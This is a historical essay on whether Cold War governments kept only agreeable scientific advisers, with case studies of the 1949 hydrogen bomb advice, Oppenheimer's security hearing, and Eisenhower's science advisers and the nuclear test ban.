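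The sociologist Chandra Mukerji studied the same profession and gave a different account of what the government was paying for. *A Fragile Power* (1989) describes scientists as an elite reserve labour force, which the state maintains much as it maintains reserve soldiers, so that their skills are available when it needs them. She drew on research funded by the Department of Energy into whether the oceans could take nuclear waste, and on expeditions funded by the National Science Foundation to hot springs on the seabed. According to Andrew Dickson, who reviewed the book in *Oceanography*, she thought it too simple to say that governments pay for research because it is useful. She concluded that most scientists deceive themselves about their autonomy and have sold their "voice".

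Mukerji's account could reconcile Forman with Kevles. A state that wants a reserve of skilled people can let them study whatever keeps them skilled, so physicists could serve their own purposes and the state's at the same time. The account is hard to test because almost any research grant fits it. One test is whether a patron drops good scientists' projects when it has no use for the results. La Vie des idées (2022) quotes Oreskes's finding that the Navy dropped such projects even when the scientists insisted on their intellectual value. That suggests the Navy wanted particular knowledge as well as a reserve of experts.

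Patrons can set the question without dictating the answer. In *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) describe a project that interviewed Soviet refugees. The military funded the project and chose its subject, but the researchers concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

### Technical argument as the price of a hearing

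Scientists who opposed the growth of nuclear arsenals usually already had their own view and had to decide how to argue for it. Rubinson's *Redefining Science* argues that the government redefined science as a strictly technical activity that served national security, and dismissed moral objections to nuclear weapons as "emotional" and unscientific. Many activist scientists responded by restricting themselves to technical arguments for arms control. When mass protests began in the 1980s, grassroots activists argued that the weapons were immoral, an argument most scientists had given up.

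On this account, the scientists adapted by keeping their aim and changing their argument for it. Patrick McGrath reached a similar conclusion about the period up to 1960 in *Scientists, Business, and the State* (2002), which describes scientists whose role had shrunk to that of technicians.

Scientists might have argued this way without any pressure from the government. *Containing science* itself notes that they thought of themselves as objective and apolitical, which discouraged moral argument. A technical objection can also persuade an official who has no moral doubts. To show that patronage caused the change, a historian needs to find scientists who made the moral case early or in private and dropped it once they knew how officials would react.

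A secret 1966 report comes close to showing that patronage changes what advisers say. It was written by Jason, a group of mainly academic scientists who study military problems for the Defense Department each summer. Primack and von Hippel say in *The Advisor's Dilemma* (1974) that a number of prominent scientists may have had private qualms about the Vietnam War, but the report opposed the bombing of North Vietnam only on the ground that it did not work.

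Bridger's evidence suggests that scientists would adapt only so far. Jacques Hymans (2016), in a review of her book *Scientists at War*, summarises her finding that elite physicists held to an ethic of responsibility, which limited what they would do for the government. In the 1950s and early 1960s they generally stayed on even when they disagreed with its choices, but from the late 1960s many left. The chemist George Kistiakowsky opposed the Vietnam War but helped to design an electronic barrier against infiltration from the North, hoping it would let the fighting wind down. According to Bridger, military leaders used the work to promote the outcomes he had wanted to prevent, and he resigned quietly.

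Departures like his make it hard to tell whether the disagreement or the loss of influence came first. Hymans suggests that each made the other worse. As long as the physicists broadly supported the confrontation with communism, they could persuade administrations to correct course. As the physicists came to oppose the policy itself, officials listened to them less, and the physicists' opposition hardened.

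Bridger adds that the government could ignore them because defence research had spread to newer firms and less prestigious universities. Physics Today's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* gives a related reason, that the armed services and defence agencies had built up their own expertise. Both explanations fit the prediction that dissenters become easier to remove when substitutes are available. But Hymans points out that Bridger read the elite scientists' papers and studied those at the newer institutions in less depth. He suspects that many of the scientists at these institutions had scruples too. Without that comparison, her evidence can't show whether the newer advisers were more compliant or just more numerous.

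Benjamin Wilson, a historian at Harvard, doubts that the elite advisers were independent to begin with. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), an interview about his book *Strange Stability*, he discusses the theory that both sides are safer if their missiles can survive a first strike. He says the advisers who promoted it had ties to weapons contractors and other military institutions, and that they applied it inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. They always argued for more weapons research and put great effort into arguing that disarmament was unrealistic. On this account, they risked little by making moderate arguments, because those arguments suited the organisations they worked for.

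The inconsistency is Wilson's best evidence, because advisers who accepted whatever the theory implied should have applied it the same way each time. Their steady support for research is weaker evidence. A scientist who sincerely thought disarmament impossible to verify would also have supported research, and Wilson accepts that some advisers did not realise whose interests they were serving.

### Learning to keep quiet

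A scientist can also adapt before he reaches an influential committee. Primack and von Hippel, both physicists, describe how advisers rise slowly through a hierarchy of advisory panels. As an adviser rises, his self-esteem and his standing with colleagues come to depend on his association with powerful people. Because scientists hardly ever discuss the ethics of advising, he is unprepared when a hard case arrives, and he copies the officials around him, who expect him to give his advice, accept the decision quietly and stay loyal to the team. Primack and von Hippel observe that nobody has risen to a high position by bypassing the government and appealing to the public.

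This climb involves both selection and adaptation. Some scientists presumably object while on a junior panel and rise no further, while others change as they rise. Only the junior panels' records could show how many did each. Primack and von Hippel, who rely on case studies and on what advisers told them, give no counts.

Bridger gives a first-hand account of adaptation, quoting the memoir of Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at Los Alamos. He recalled that some of those working on the atomic bomb secretly hoped it would prove impossible, but their misgivings faded "imperceptibly" as the daily work absorbed them. When Germany surrendered, he did not think of quitting, and Bridger names only one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, who objected to carrying on. Weisskopf was writing more than forty years later, but he had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed him. He blamed attachment to the task,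 so an adviser may come to accept a patron's aim even when nobody is threatening his job.

### Does confidentiality buy influence?

Advisers who keep an unwelcome finding to themselves usually say they do so to stay effective, because officials would stop consulting them if they spoke out and might bring in a yes-man. Some also compare themselves to lawyers, who keep their clients' secrets, or say that the President alone answers to the voters. Primack and von Hippel reply that an adviser's client is the public, and that citizens can't hold a president to account if they never hear the facts.

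The practical argument for staying quiet depends on numbers that advisers tend to get wrong. Suppose an adviser expects a 20% chance of changing each of the next five decisions if he stays quiet now, and a 30% chance of changing the present one if he goes public. Silence seems better, since he would expect to change one decision on average rather than 0.3. But Primack and von Hippel say that people in politics often have to cut their hopes by a factor of ten once a fight begins. At 2% a decision, he would expect to change only 0.1 decisions by staying quiet, and speaking out is the better choice. If his replacement would have made the same arguments, staying quiet achieves even less. His estimate for going public needs the same scrutiny, since it may be just as inflated.

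Confidential advice has a mixed record. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara attached the conclusions of the 1966 Jason report to a memorandum in which he opposed more bombing, so they reached President Lyndon Johnson, but Johnson continued the bombing. The Pentagon partly adopted the scientists' other proposal, the electronic barrier, so their advice changed how the war was fought but not its course. One leader of the study later gave up all his government posts and called himself "a dupe". The Food and Nutrition Board of the National Academy of Sciences expressed concern to the Food and Drug Administration about cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, for almost fifteen years. The agency ignored the board, and its members did not take the matter to the public.

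Publicity sometimes worked better. After someone leaked an advisory report that cleared the herbicide 2,4,5-T, independent scientists criticised it and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency rejected its recommendation. The official advisers had been too lenient, and outsiders could correct them only because the report was no longer secret. Primack and von Hippel caution that the case was unusual because an organised group of scientists was ready to take up the issue. Scientists also campaigned openly after the Second World War to put atomic energy under a civilian agency, and Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* credits them with significant influence on that outcome. But Bridger counts it as the only one of their three main goals in which they had any success. They failed to prevent the use of the bomb on Japan or to have its secrets shared with the Allies.

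Advisers have also succeeded through quiet persuasion. According to Hymans, Bridger shows that the efforts of Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, were crucial to the test ban treaty of 1963. She also credits patient prodding by scientists inside the Nixon administration with helping to curtail the use of chemical defoliants in Vietnam. Primack and von Hippel were writing about administrations that had misled the public, so their cases probably understate how often private advice works. Private successes are also hard to study, because an official who quietly drops a bad idea on an adviser's word leaves little evidence.

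Confidentiality helps an adviser keep his access. It can also reduce his influence, because officials have less reason to heed an objection when they know Congress and the public will never hear it. Primack and von Hippel cite a White House panel on the safety of underground nuclear tests. The panel advised the government, where national security allowed, to publish safety information and discuss the risks openly before deciding. The administration suppressed the report until a Senate committee forced its release a year later.

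## What became of the scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949?

In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee secretly advised the Atomic Energy Commission against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman decided to go ahead. Eight of the committee's nine members had signed a written opinion before he decided, so historians don't have to infer their views from their later jobs.

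### What the committee advised

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Several physicists, including Edward Teller at Los Alamos and Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon, then called the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. In the Super, an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium was cheap, and the only limit on the size of the explosion was how much an aircraft or ship could carry.

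The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even if the country made a concerted effort. The members warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and they weren't sure that the bomb would destroy more area per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. They did not object to nuclear weapons in general, and they asked for faster work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and for studies of new plants to produce more fissionable material.

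The eight members present agreed that an all-out effort on the Super would be wrong at that moment, but they differed over how to renounce it. Six signed a majority annex: Oppenheimer, the chairman; James Conant, the president of Harvard; Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech; Oliver Buckley of Bell Laboratories; the engineer Hartley Rowe; and the metallurgist Cyril Smith. They wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and "should never be produced". They argued that the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built and used a Super.

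In a separate annex, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to say that developing it was wrong on ethical principles, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, quotes a letter he had sent Oppenheimer two weeks earlier, in which he wrote that he would have to hear good arguments before he could find "sufficient courage to recommend not going toward such a program". He was leaning towards the bomb, so he shouldn't be counted among its opponents. Nobody has established whether Oppenheimer discussed the letter with the others.

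The estimate of the odds was advice on means, but the statement that the country should never produce the weapon went beyond the committee's legal mandate because it was advice on ends.

### Had the government already decided?

In October 1949 the government had no settled aim for the committee to oppose. The five commissioners, whom the committee advised directly, were divided. On 9 November their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum setting out both sides (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control, and to build the weapon if that failed and the Defense Department agreed.

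The armed forces hadn't asked for the Super either. Strauss, who soon became its strongest advocate on the Commission, complained in early November that the commissioners didn't know whether the military wanted it. Later that month the Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have such a weapon. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, had wanted it from the start and told Teller that the advisers' report made him sick. The advisers therefore began with a majority of the Commission on their side and a powerful senator against them.

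They met again in early December, and Oppenheimer told the commissioners that no member wished to change the views in the October report. But Buckley had softened his position. He still opposed an all-out effort, but he now favoured a thorough study of the weapon and thought the country should not publicly renounce research on it. In January the Joint Chiefs also saw no need for a crash programme, although they wanted an immediate effort to find out whether the bomb would work. Buckley's new position was close to the compromise Truman adopted several weeks after the December meeting.

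The committee then lost its chance to be heard on the question, although every member kept his seat. The Joint Chiefs had written a critique of its advice, and Lilienthal asked permission to show it to Oppenheimer. A White House official replied on 23 January that Truman considered the paper confidential advice to himself and that Lilienthal should show it only to the other commissioners, so the advisers could not answer it. McMahon had complained on 20 January that they had gone far beyond their competence by raising moral and political objections. Hewlett and Duncan partly agree with him. They think advisers who opposed the Super on nontechnical grounds gave up the protection that technical advisers enjoy and exposed themselves to political attack.

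Truman made his decision on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting with Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence that Lilienthal timed at seven minutes. An article published by Oxford University Press quotes Truman as asking, "What the hell are we waiting for?" He told them he thought the United States should never use such weapons, but that Soviet behaviour left him no choice. In a letter to Lilienthal, summarised in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he directed the Commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), he told the public only that the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. According to The New York Review of Books, a secret order in March called for an all-out effort.

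The advisers had some influence on how the government reached its decision but little on the result. Lilienthal reminded Secretary of State Dean Acheson in January that nobody would have examined the basic issues if the Commission had supported the Super in November. But Smyth told Congress that the debate had not seriously delayed work at Los Alamos.

On the afternoon of the decision, Lilienthal told the committee what had happened and said its members must stay silent in public. Some thought they should resign. He urged them not to leave so soon that it would look like a protest, and they stayed.

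### The nine careers

| Member | Position in October 1949 | Left the committee | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Opposed (majority annex) | 1952 | Chaired a State Department panel, 1952–53; lost his clearance in 1954 |
| Conant | Opposed (majority annex) | 1952 | High commissioner and then ambassador in West Germany, 1953–57 |
| DuBridge | Opposed (majority annex) | 1952 | Science adviser to President Nixon, 1969–70 |
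| Buckley | Opposed (majority annex) | 1954 | First chairman of a new Science Advisory Committee, 1951–52 |
| Rowe | Opposed (majority annex) | 1950 | Worked mainly in industry |
| Smith | Opposed (majority annex) | By early 1952 | Worked mainly in university research |
| Fermi | Opposed (minority annex) | 1950 | Worked on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos; died in 1954 |
| Rabi | Opposed (minority annex) | 1956 | Chaired the committee from 1952; later a White House adviser |
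| Seaborg | Absent; leaned in favour | 1950 | Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, 1961–71 |

When Buckley and colleagues signed their account of the committee's work in early 1952, Fermi, Rowe, Seaborg and Smith had already left. That December, Physics Today's *Miscellany* (1952) reported that Truman had appointed James Fisk, John Warner and Eugene Wigner to succeed Conant, DuBridge and Oppenheimer. In just over three years, the number of signers of the 1949 advice still on the committee had fallen from eight to two. At least three of the seven newcomers (Wigner, Willard Libby and John von Neumann) had favoured the hydrogen bomb.

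The law accounts for most of the timing of this turnover, although the turnover looks like selection. The Atomic Energy Act set six-year terms but staggered the first ones, so that three ended in August 1950 and three in August 1952. Fermi, Rowe and Seaborg left in 1950, and Conant, DuBridge and Oppenheimer in 1952. None of the six was reappointed. Seaborg was not one of the bomb's opponents but left in the same way as the five who were, so the failure to reappoint them is weak evidence that they were punished. The choice of successors is better evidence that officials wanted a friendlier committee. Oppenheimer also faced pressure from outside the committee, since Teller told the FBI in 1952 that he wanted him off it.

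Several opponents moved on to other important posts. In 1951, about fifteen months after rejecting their advice, Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee in the office that planned wartime mobilisation, with Buckley as chairman and Conant, DuBridge and Oppenheimer as members. Eisenhower sent Conant to West Germany, although Lilienthal had thought the General Advisory Committee might well have favoured the Super without Conant. Time reported that Rabi was heading the Science Advisory Committee when it moved into the White House.

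Fermi and Rabi had made the most openly moral case of anyone on the committee, but their later treatment does not fit the suspicion of moral objectors that *Containing science* describes. The Commission gave Fermi a special award in 1954. Rabi's appointment expired that year, a few months after he had defended Oppenheimer at his security hearing, but the government reappointed him after a short gap. The other committee members then voted unanimously to keep him as chairman.

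By that time, however, Rabi and his colleagues had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb and were helping to develop it. Fermi worked on calculations for it at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950. In 1951 Oppenheimer supported a new design by Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. The committee, with Rabi as chairman, planned to study how to get the largest possible explosion from a bomb that existing aircraft could carry.

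Fermi and Rabi may have had good reasons for helping with a weapon they had advised against. The 1949 design was so doubtful that the physicist Robert Serber, who went to the October meeting on Lawrence's behalf, was already convinced it would never work. An adviser who had objected that the project would waste scarce material could honestly change his mind when a better design appeared. But a better design would not remove a moral objection to a weapon of unlimited power. Fermi and Rabi may have decided that their duty was to help once the President had chosen, or that a Soviet bomb was now certain and refusing would achieve nothing.

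Four of the eight opponents therefore went on to senior official posts, which is evidence against the idea that a government keeps only advisers who have always agreed with it. It is much weaker evidence against the requirement version of the claim, because the four had disagreed while the question was open and had largely accepted the decision afterwards. A government that demanded agreement only after it had decided could have kept all of them.

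### How Oppenheimer lost his clearance

Oppenheimer resisted for longer. In April 1952 the State Department appointed him to a panel of five consultants on disarmament, and he became its chairman. The panel proposed postponing the first test of a hydrogen device, which was due on 1 November. Its members argued that a successful test would spur the Soviet Union to greater efforts, and that the two countries could instead agree to ban such tests, since each could monitor compliance from outside the other's territory. Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, replied that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it.

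The government had been committed to the hydrogen bomb for more than two years, so the panel was opposing a settled aim. In October Acheson and the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, dismissed the proposal at a meeting of the National Security Council, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal, and the test took place on schedule.

The panel had more success with its final report, submitted in January 1953, shortly before Eisenhower took office. It recommended telling the public more about the dangers of nuclear war. Eisenhower liked this idea, which led to a publicity plan called Operation Candor and contributed to his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953. He did not adopt the wider disarmament plan that the panel had attached to it. Even so, Oppenheimer had influenced a new president after losing his seat on the General Advisory Committee.

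Fifteen days after the speech, the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges. The Commission had kept Oppenheimer as a consultant after 1952, which preserved his clearance. But Strauss became its chairman in July 1953, and in November William Borden, McMahon's former chief aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower then ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Nichols's charges covered Oppenheimer's past associations with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In *Oppenheimer Replies*, Oppenheimer (1954) quoted Nichols's question of whether employing him as a consultant was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security".

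A board of three heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Polenberg's (2002) edition of the transcript, records Rabi's objection that the proceeding was unnecessary: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". Oppenheimer's consultancy with the Commission was due to end on 30 June anyway. But other parts of the government could consult him as long as he held a clearance, as the State Department had done in 1952. By revoking his clearance, the Commission prevented them from consulting him as well.

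The advice of 1949 took up much of the hearing. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces an exchange in which Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, asked Oppenheimer about the annex's statement that the country should never produce a super bomb. Oppenheimer had suggested that the committee's opposition was neither unqualified nor permanent. He conceded that the annex opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort. Robb also challenged his claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous.

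On 27 May the board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the Commission also voted against restoring it, four to one. Smyth, one of the three commissioners who had opposed the Super in 1949, dissented.

### His advice, his past or Strauss?

The government could act against Oppenheimer and not the other seven signers because none of them had a record comparable to his. He had many communist friends and relatives before and during the war. In 1943 he told a security officer that George Eltenton had tried to approach people on the atomic project through intermediaries. The intermediary was Oppenheimer's friend Haakon Chevalier, who had approached Oppenheimer himself. In *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols*, Oppenheimer acknowledged that he had mentioned neither Chevalier nor himself until General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, pressed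 him for details.

Oppenheimer's past associations do not explain why his case was reopened in 1953, because the Commission, with Strauss as a member, had reviewed his file and cleared him in 1947. Eisenhower had since tightened the rules, and a strict official might have reopened the case whatever Oppenheimer had said about weapons. But Borden's letter and Nichols's charges both discussed the hydrogen bomb at length, which suggests that the case was about more than old friendships.

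Oppenheimer's advice in 1949 can't fully explain why he lost his clearance either, because seven other men gave the same advice and kept theirs. Unlike most of them, he continued to resist in 1952. But Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, took the proposal to delay the test to Acheson in person and kept his clearance. Allen Dulles, another member of the panel, became head of the CIA in 1953.

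The official reasons for denying Oppenheimer a security clearance conflict. The board's majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Commission's majority relied on his character and associations, and said it attached no importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate. The commissioners had a motive for saying so, since many scientists already believed that the government was punishing advice. *Scientists React to Board Verdict* (1954), from the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, quotes two columnists who reported that scientists thought the charges had nothing to do with security.

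Strauss's hostility explains more of the timing. Oppenheimer had ridiculed him before a congressional committee in 1949, over the export of radioactive isotopes, and the two men then led opposite sides in the argument over the Super. Dean, like Strauss, had wanted the bomb and rejected the General Advisory Committee's advice, and he found its attempt to win him over irritating. Yet as Strauss's predecessor as chairman of the Commission, from 1950 to 1953, he kept Oppenheimer as a consultant, and at the hearing he called him a man of "complete integrity".

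The quarrel over the bomb had deepened Strauss's dislike of Oppenheimer, so the dislike and the advice were not separate causes. Oppenheimer's enemies probably wanted to remove him mainly because of the advice, and used his past to make a case that a board could accept. If Dean had still been chairman in late 1953, Oppenheimer might well have kept his clearance. This fits the prediction that dissenters are most at risk after a change of leader, but it is a single case, and a tighter security rule was introduced at about the same time as the chairman changed.

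### The scientists who supported the bomb

Three prominent supporters of the hydrogen bomb did well. In 1952 the Commission set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, as Teller had urged, and made it a branch of Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley. Teller joined the General Advisory Committee in 1956 and later directed Livermore. Von Neumann was on the committee by early 1952 and became a commissioner in 1955. In its July 1956 report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) listed him and Libby among the four commissioners serving under Strauss.

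Agreement with the government may not be the only reason von Neumann and Lawrence kept their influence. Von Neumann was one of the world's leading mathematicians and a pioneer of computing, which hydrogen bomb design required. He testified in Oppenheimer's favour in 1954, and Eisenhower still nominated him to the Atomic Energy Commission that autumn. Lawrence had won a Nobel Prize and was running a large laboratory well before 1949, so he would probably have remained powerful whatever he thought of the hydrogen bomb.

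Teller's case is harder to judge because the government had reason to value both his skill and his support. He helped invent the design that worked, but he was unusually well placed to do so because he had kept working on the problem when others thought it hopeless or wrong. His skill and his support had reinforced each other. Personal ties also mattered, since all three men were on good terms with Strauss.

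Teller and the advisory committee disagreed mainly about whether the country should want the weapon, so officials did not favour him for a more optimistic forecast. At Los Alamos in November 1949, he told McMahon that the chance of success was better than 50 per cent. John Manley, the committee's secretary, took this as another sign that Teller's enthusiasm was running ahead of his scientific judgement. Yet two weeks earlier Manley had helped to draft the committee's own report, which gave nearly the same odds.

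### How much nine cases can prove

One of the eight opponents lost his clearance, and none of these three supporters did. That difference means very little, because picking one of the eleven men at random would have picked an opponent 73% of the time. The three supporters are also a poor comparison group, because historians remember them partly for how far they rose. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, also spoke publicly for the hydrogen bomb, in January 1950, but never gained a comparable place in weapons policy.

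The opponents were also unusually hard to replace. Fermi and Rabi had Nobel Prizes, Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos, and Conant and DuBridge ran major universities. Advisers with less standing might have suffered more for the same opinion. The careers of Rowe and Smith, the two members about whom least is known, would be the best evidence of whether they did.

Of the eight advisers, only Oppenheimer is known to have formally opposed the hydrogen bomb again after Truman's decision, so we can't tell from the other seven careers how the government would have treated an adviser who kept opposing it.

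## Did the White House science advisers of 1957 to 1973 keep access by agreeing with presidents?

People who doubt that governments keep only agreeable experts often cite the President's Science Advisory Committee. From late 1957 its members, many of them academic physicists, urged presidents to stop nuclear tests and to distrust missile defense plans. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon often disagreed with them, yet the committee stayed in the White House for fifteen years. It is a counterexample only if its members were opposing the presidents' own aims, and not just those of the two agencies.

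### From neglect to the White House

The scientists had an advisory committee for years before a president listened to them. According to *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007), Truman never sought advice from the Science Advisory Committee he set up in 1951, and its members nearly resigned together. They waited to see whether Eisenhower would make better use of them, but he gave them little encouragement for more than four years. Early in 1957 his defence secretary cut support for basic research by 10%. Rabi, who became the committee's chairman, took his worries about research to the White House and got only sympathy.

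The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Eleven days later Eisenhower met the committee, and Rabi urged him to appoint a science adviser. James Killian, the president of MIT, suggested a new committee to support the adviser. Eisenhower agreed to both and appointed Killian as adviser on 7 November. The new committee was in place by 1 December.

Eisenhower needed the members more than before, because the public was alarmed and each armed service was pressing for its own missile programme. The members had not come to agree with him in those few weeks. Kistiakowsky, who succeeded Killian in 1959, recalled that scientists seemed "less tainted by particular interests" than others who offered advice.

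### What Eisenhower and his agencies already wanted

By then, Eisenhower had wanted a way out of the nuclear arms race for years. In the National Security Council (1954) minutes for 27 May 1954, he called a future of more and more bombs "a matter of despair" and thought it wrong simply to reject a halt to nuclear tests. He also saw a propaganda advantage in a halt. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes his complaint that month that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

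The armed forces opposed a halt to nuclear testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954) that the Soviet Union was certain to cheat, and that any political gain would be brief while the military harm would probably be permanent. The Atomic Energy Commission was less united. The official *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956) lists a proposal by one commissioner, Thomas Murray, to consider a moratorium on large tests. But the chairman, Lewis Strauss, who spoke for the Commission at the White House, firmly opposed a moratorium.

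On 23 June 1954, according to the National Security Council (1954) minutes, Strauss told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union could probably conceal tests of up to 50 kilotons, or 50,000 tons of TNT, and that the United States needed more tests to develop a weapon against bombers. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, said that everyone on the committee that studied a test moratorium had hoped to recommend one, but that reason had led them to the opposite conclusion. Eisenhower accepted this. He added that he would be the first to endorse abolishing atomic weapons if anyone found a foolproof way to do it, because he was sure the United States could win any other kind of war.

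Eisenhower's later record on nuclear testing is mixed. In a 1956 statement, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, he defended continued hydrogen bomb tests as necessary and safe. In June 1957, Teller and Lawrence visited him to promote bombs with very little fallout. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, he then predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" at a news conference, and Dulles urged him not to reverse his position on a test ban. Two months later, in *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*, Eisenhower (1957) offered to suspend tests for up to two years if the Soviet Union accepted inspection and agreed to stop producing material for bombs.

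So before the committee moved into the White House, Eisenhower wanted a halt but would not risk Soviet cheating to get one. The evidence on military spending is thinner but suggests he favoured restraint. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957) records him telling Rabi in March 1957 that the United States could not maintain old-fashioned forces all around the world. That May, according to a *Memorandum of Conference With the President* (1957), he asked Strauss whether the Commission had begun "overrefining" its weapons, although he approved its programme.

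### The technical case for a halt

On 29 October 1957, with Strauss in the room, Rabi gave Eisenhower a military reason to consider halting nuclear tests. His committee believed that Soviet missile warheads would have the same weakness as early American ones: a nuclear explosion within several miles could set them off too soon, with only a small blast. If the Soviet Union kept testing, it would find and fix the fault. In 1949 Rabi had asked Truman to renounce the hydrogen bomb on ethical principles. Eisenhower had told the National Security Council in 1954 that the morality of using such weapons was not what mattered, and Rabi now argued to him that a halt would help keep the American lead.

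The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records Eisenhower's reply that he had often said the country should agree to stop testing while it was ahead. He said this after hearing the advice, so it is weaker evidence of his earlier aims than the 1954 minutes. He also worried about how to explain a sudden reversal to the public and allies. Strauss questioned the committee's assumptions. Eisenhower told the rival groups of scientists to meet and work out, among other things, whether a country could test without being caught.

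Early in 1958 a working group under Bethe studied how well the United States could monitor a halt to nuclear testing and what each side would lose from it. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of official papers, lists the group's ten members. All except Bethe came from the Air Force, the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission, the weapons laboratories or the CIA. The group reported in late March and made no recommendation.

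The science committee then spent three days discussing the report at an air base in Puerto Rico. The committee concluded that a halt would leave the United States technically ahead for at least several years, and that the country could not keep that lead without one (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1959). Rigden mentions one dissenting vote. Strauss could hardly dismiss a technical report that his own staff had helped to write, and Eisenhower no longer had to rely on Strauss to interpret it.

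That summer Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva to discuss how to detect tests. James Fisk, a member of the committee, chaired the American delegation. Monitors can detect an explosion from radioactive debris in the air, sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals, but a small underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake. Burr and Montford report that the experts concluded a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to 1 kiloton, and 90% of underground ones down to 5 kilotons. Strauss's 1954 figure of 50 kilotons had not assumed such a network. On 22 August 1958, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

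The scientists' influence is most likely to show in the terms of that offer. A year earlier Eisenhower had insisted that the Soviet Union also agree to stop making material for bombs, but he now dropped that condition. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange with Moscow dates the start of this change to 8 April, when he offered technical talks on inspecting a test halt. He and Dulles agreed that day that supervision and control in any field would be a step forward. Bethe's report had already gone to the National Security Council, but the meeting in Puerto Rico had only just begun.

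Other pressures also pushed Eisenhower toward a halt in testing. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt at the end of March, just after finishing a series of tests. According to a State Department paper, Dulles's disarmament advisers agreed in April that the testing issue was the key to persuading the world of America's peaceful intentions. Strauss left the Commission in June. Eisenhower might have stopped testing in 1958 without his scientists, but he would have had a much weaker answer to the doubts about detection that had helped defeat the idea in 1954.

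The scientists later brought Eisenhower unwelcome news on the same subject. American underground tests in the autumn of 1958 suggested that the Geneva network would have much more trouble than expected in telling explosions from earthquakes. The committee announced this through the White House in January 1959, although it weakened the case for a treaty that most members wanted. The new estimate eventually proved wrong, but it carried weight at the time, as Calvert's argument predicts for an objection from an ally. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that the President saw possible merit in a scheme permitting underground tests of up to perhaps 10 kilotons.

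The Soviet Union shot down a spy plane in May 1960, and the quarrel that followed ended Eisenhower's chance of a test ban treaty. Kennedy concluded a treaty in 1963 that banned tests everywhere except underground. The scientists had helped to end American tests in the atmosphere, but the weapons laboratories routinely went on testing underground.

### Rewarded dissent, or service to a president?

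Eisenhower may have rewarded dissent. Bethe and Rabi contradicted the Commission, the Joint Chiefs and the country's best-known weapons scientists, and gained direct access to him. Or they may instead have gained it by serving the most powerful patron in a divided government. Eisenhower wanted a halt to nuclear testing, his agencies didn't, and he promoted the scientists who could help him overrule them.

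The evidence from before November 1957 favours the second reading. The historian Benjamin Greene also finds, in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, that Eisenhower personally wanted a test ban. The committee's members agreed on testing with the president who kept them, so on that issue the committee is not a counterexample to the requirement version of the claim.

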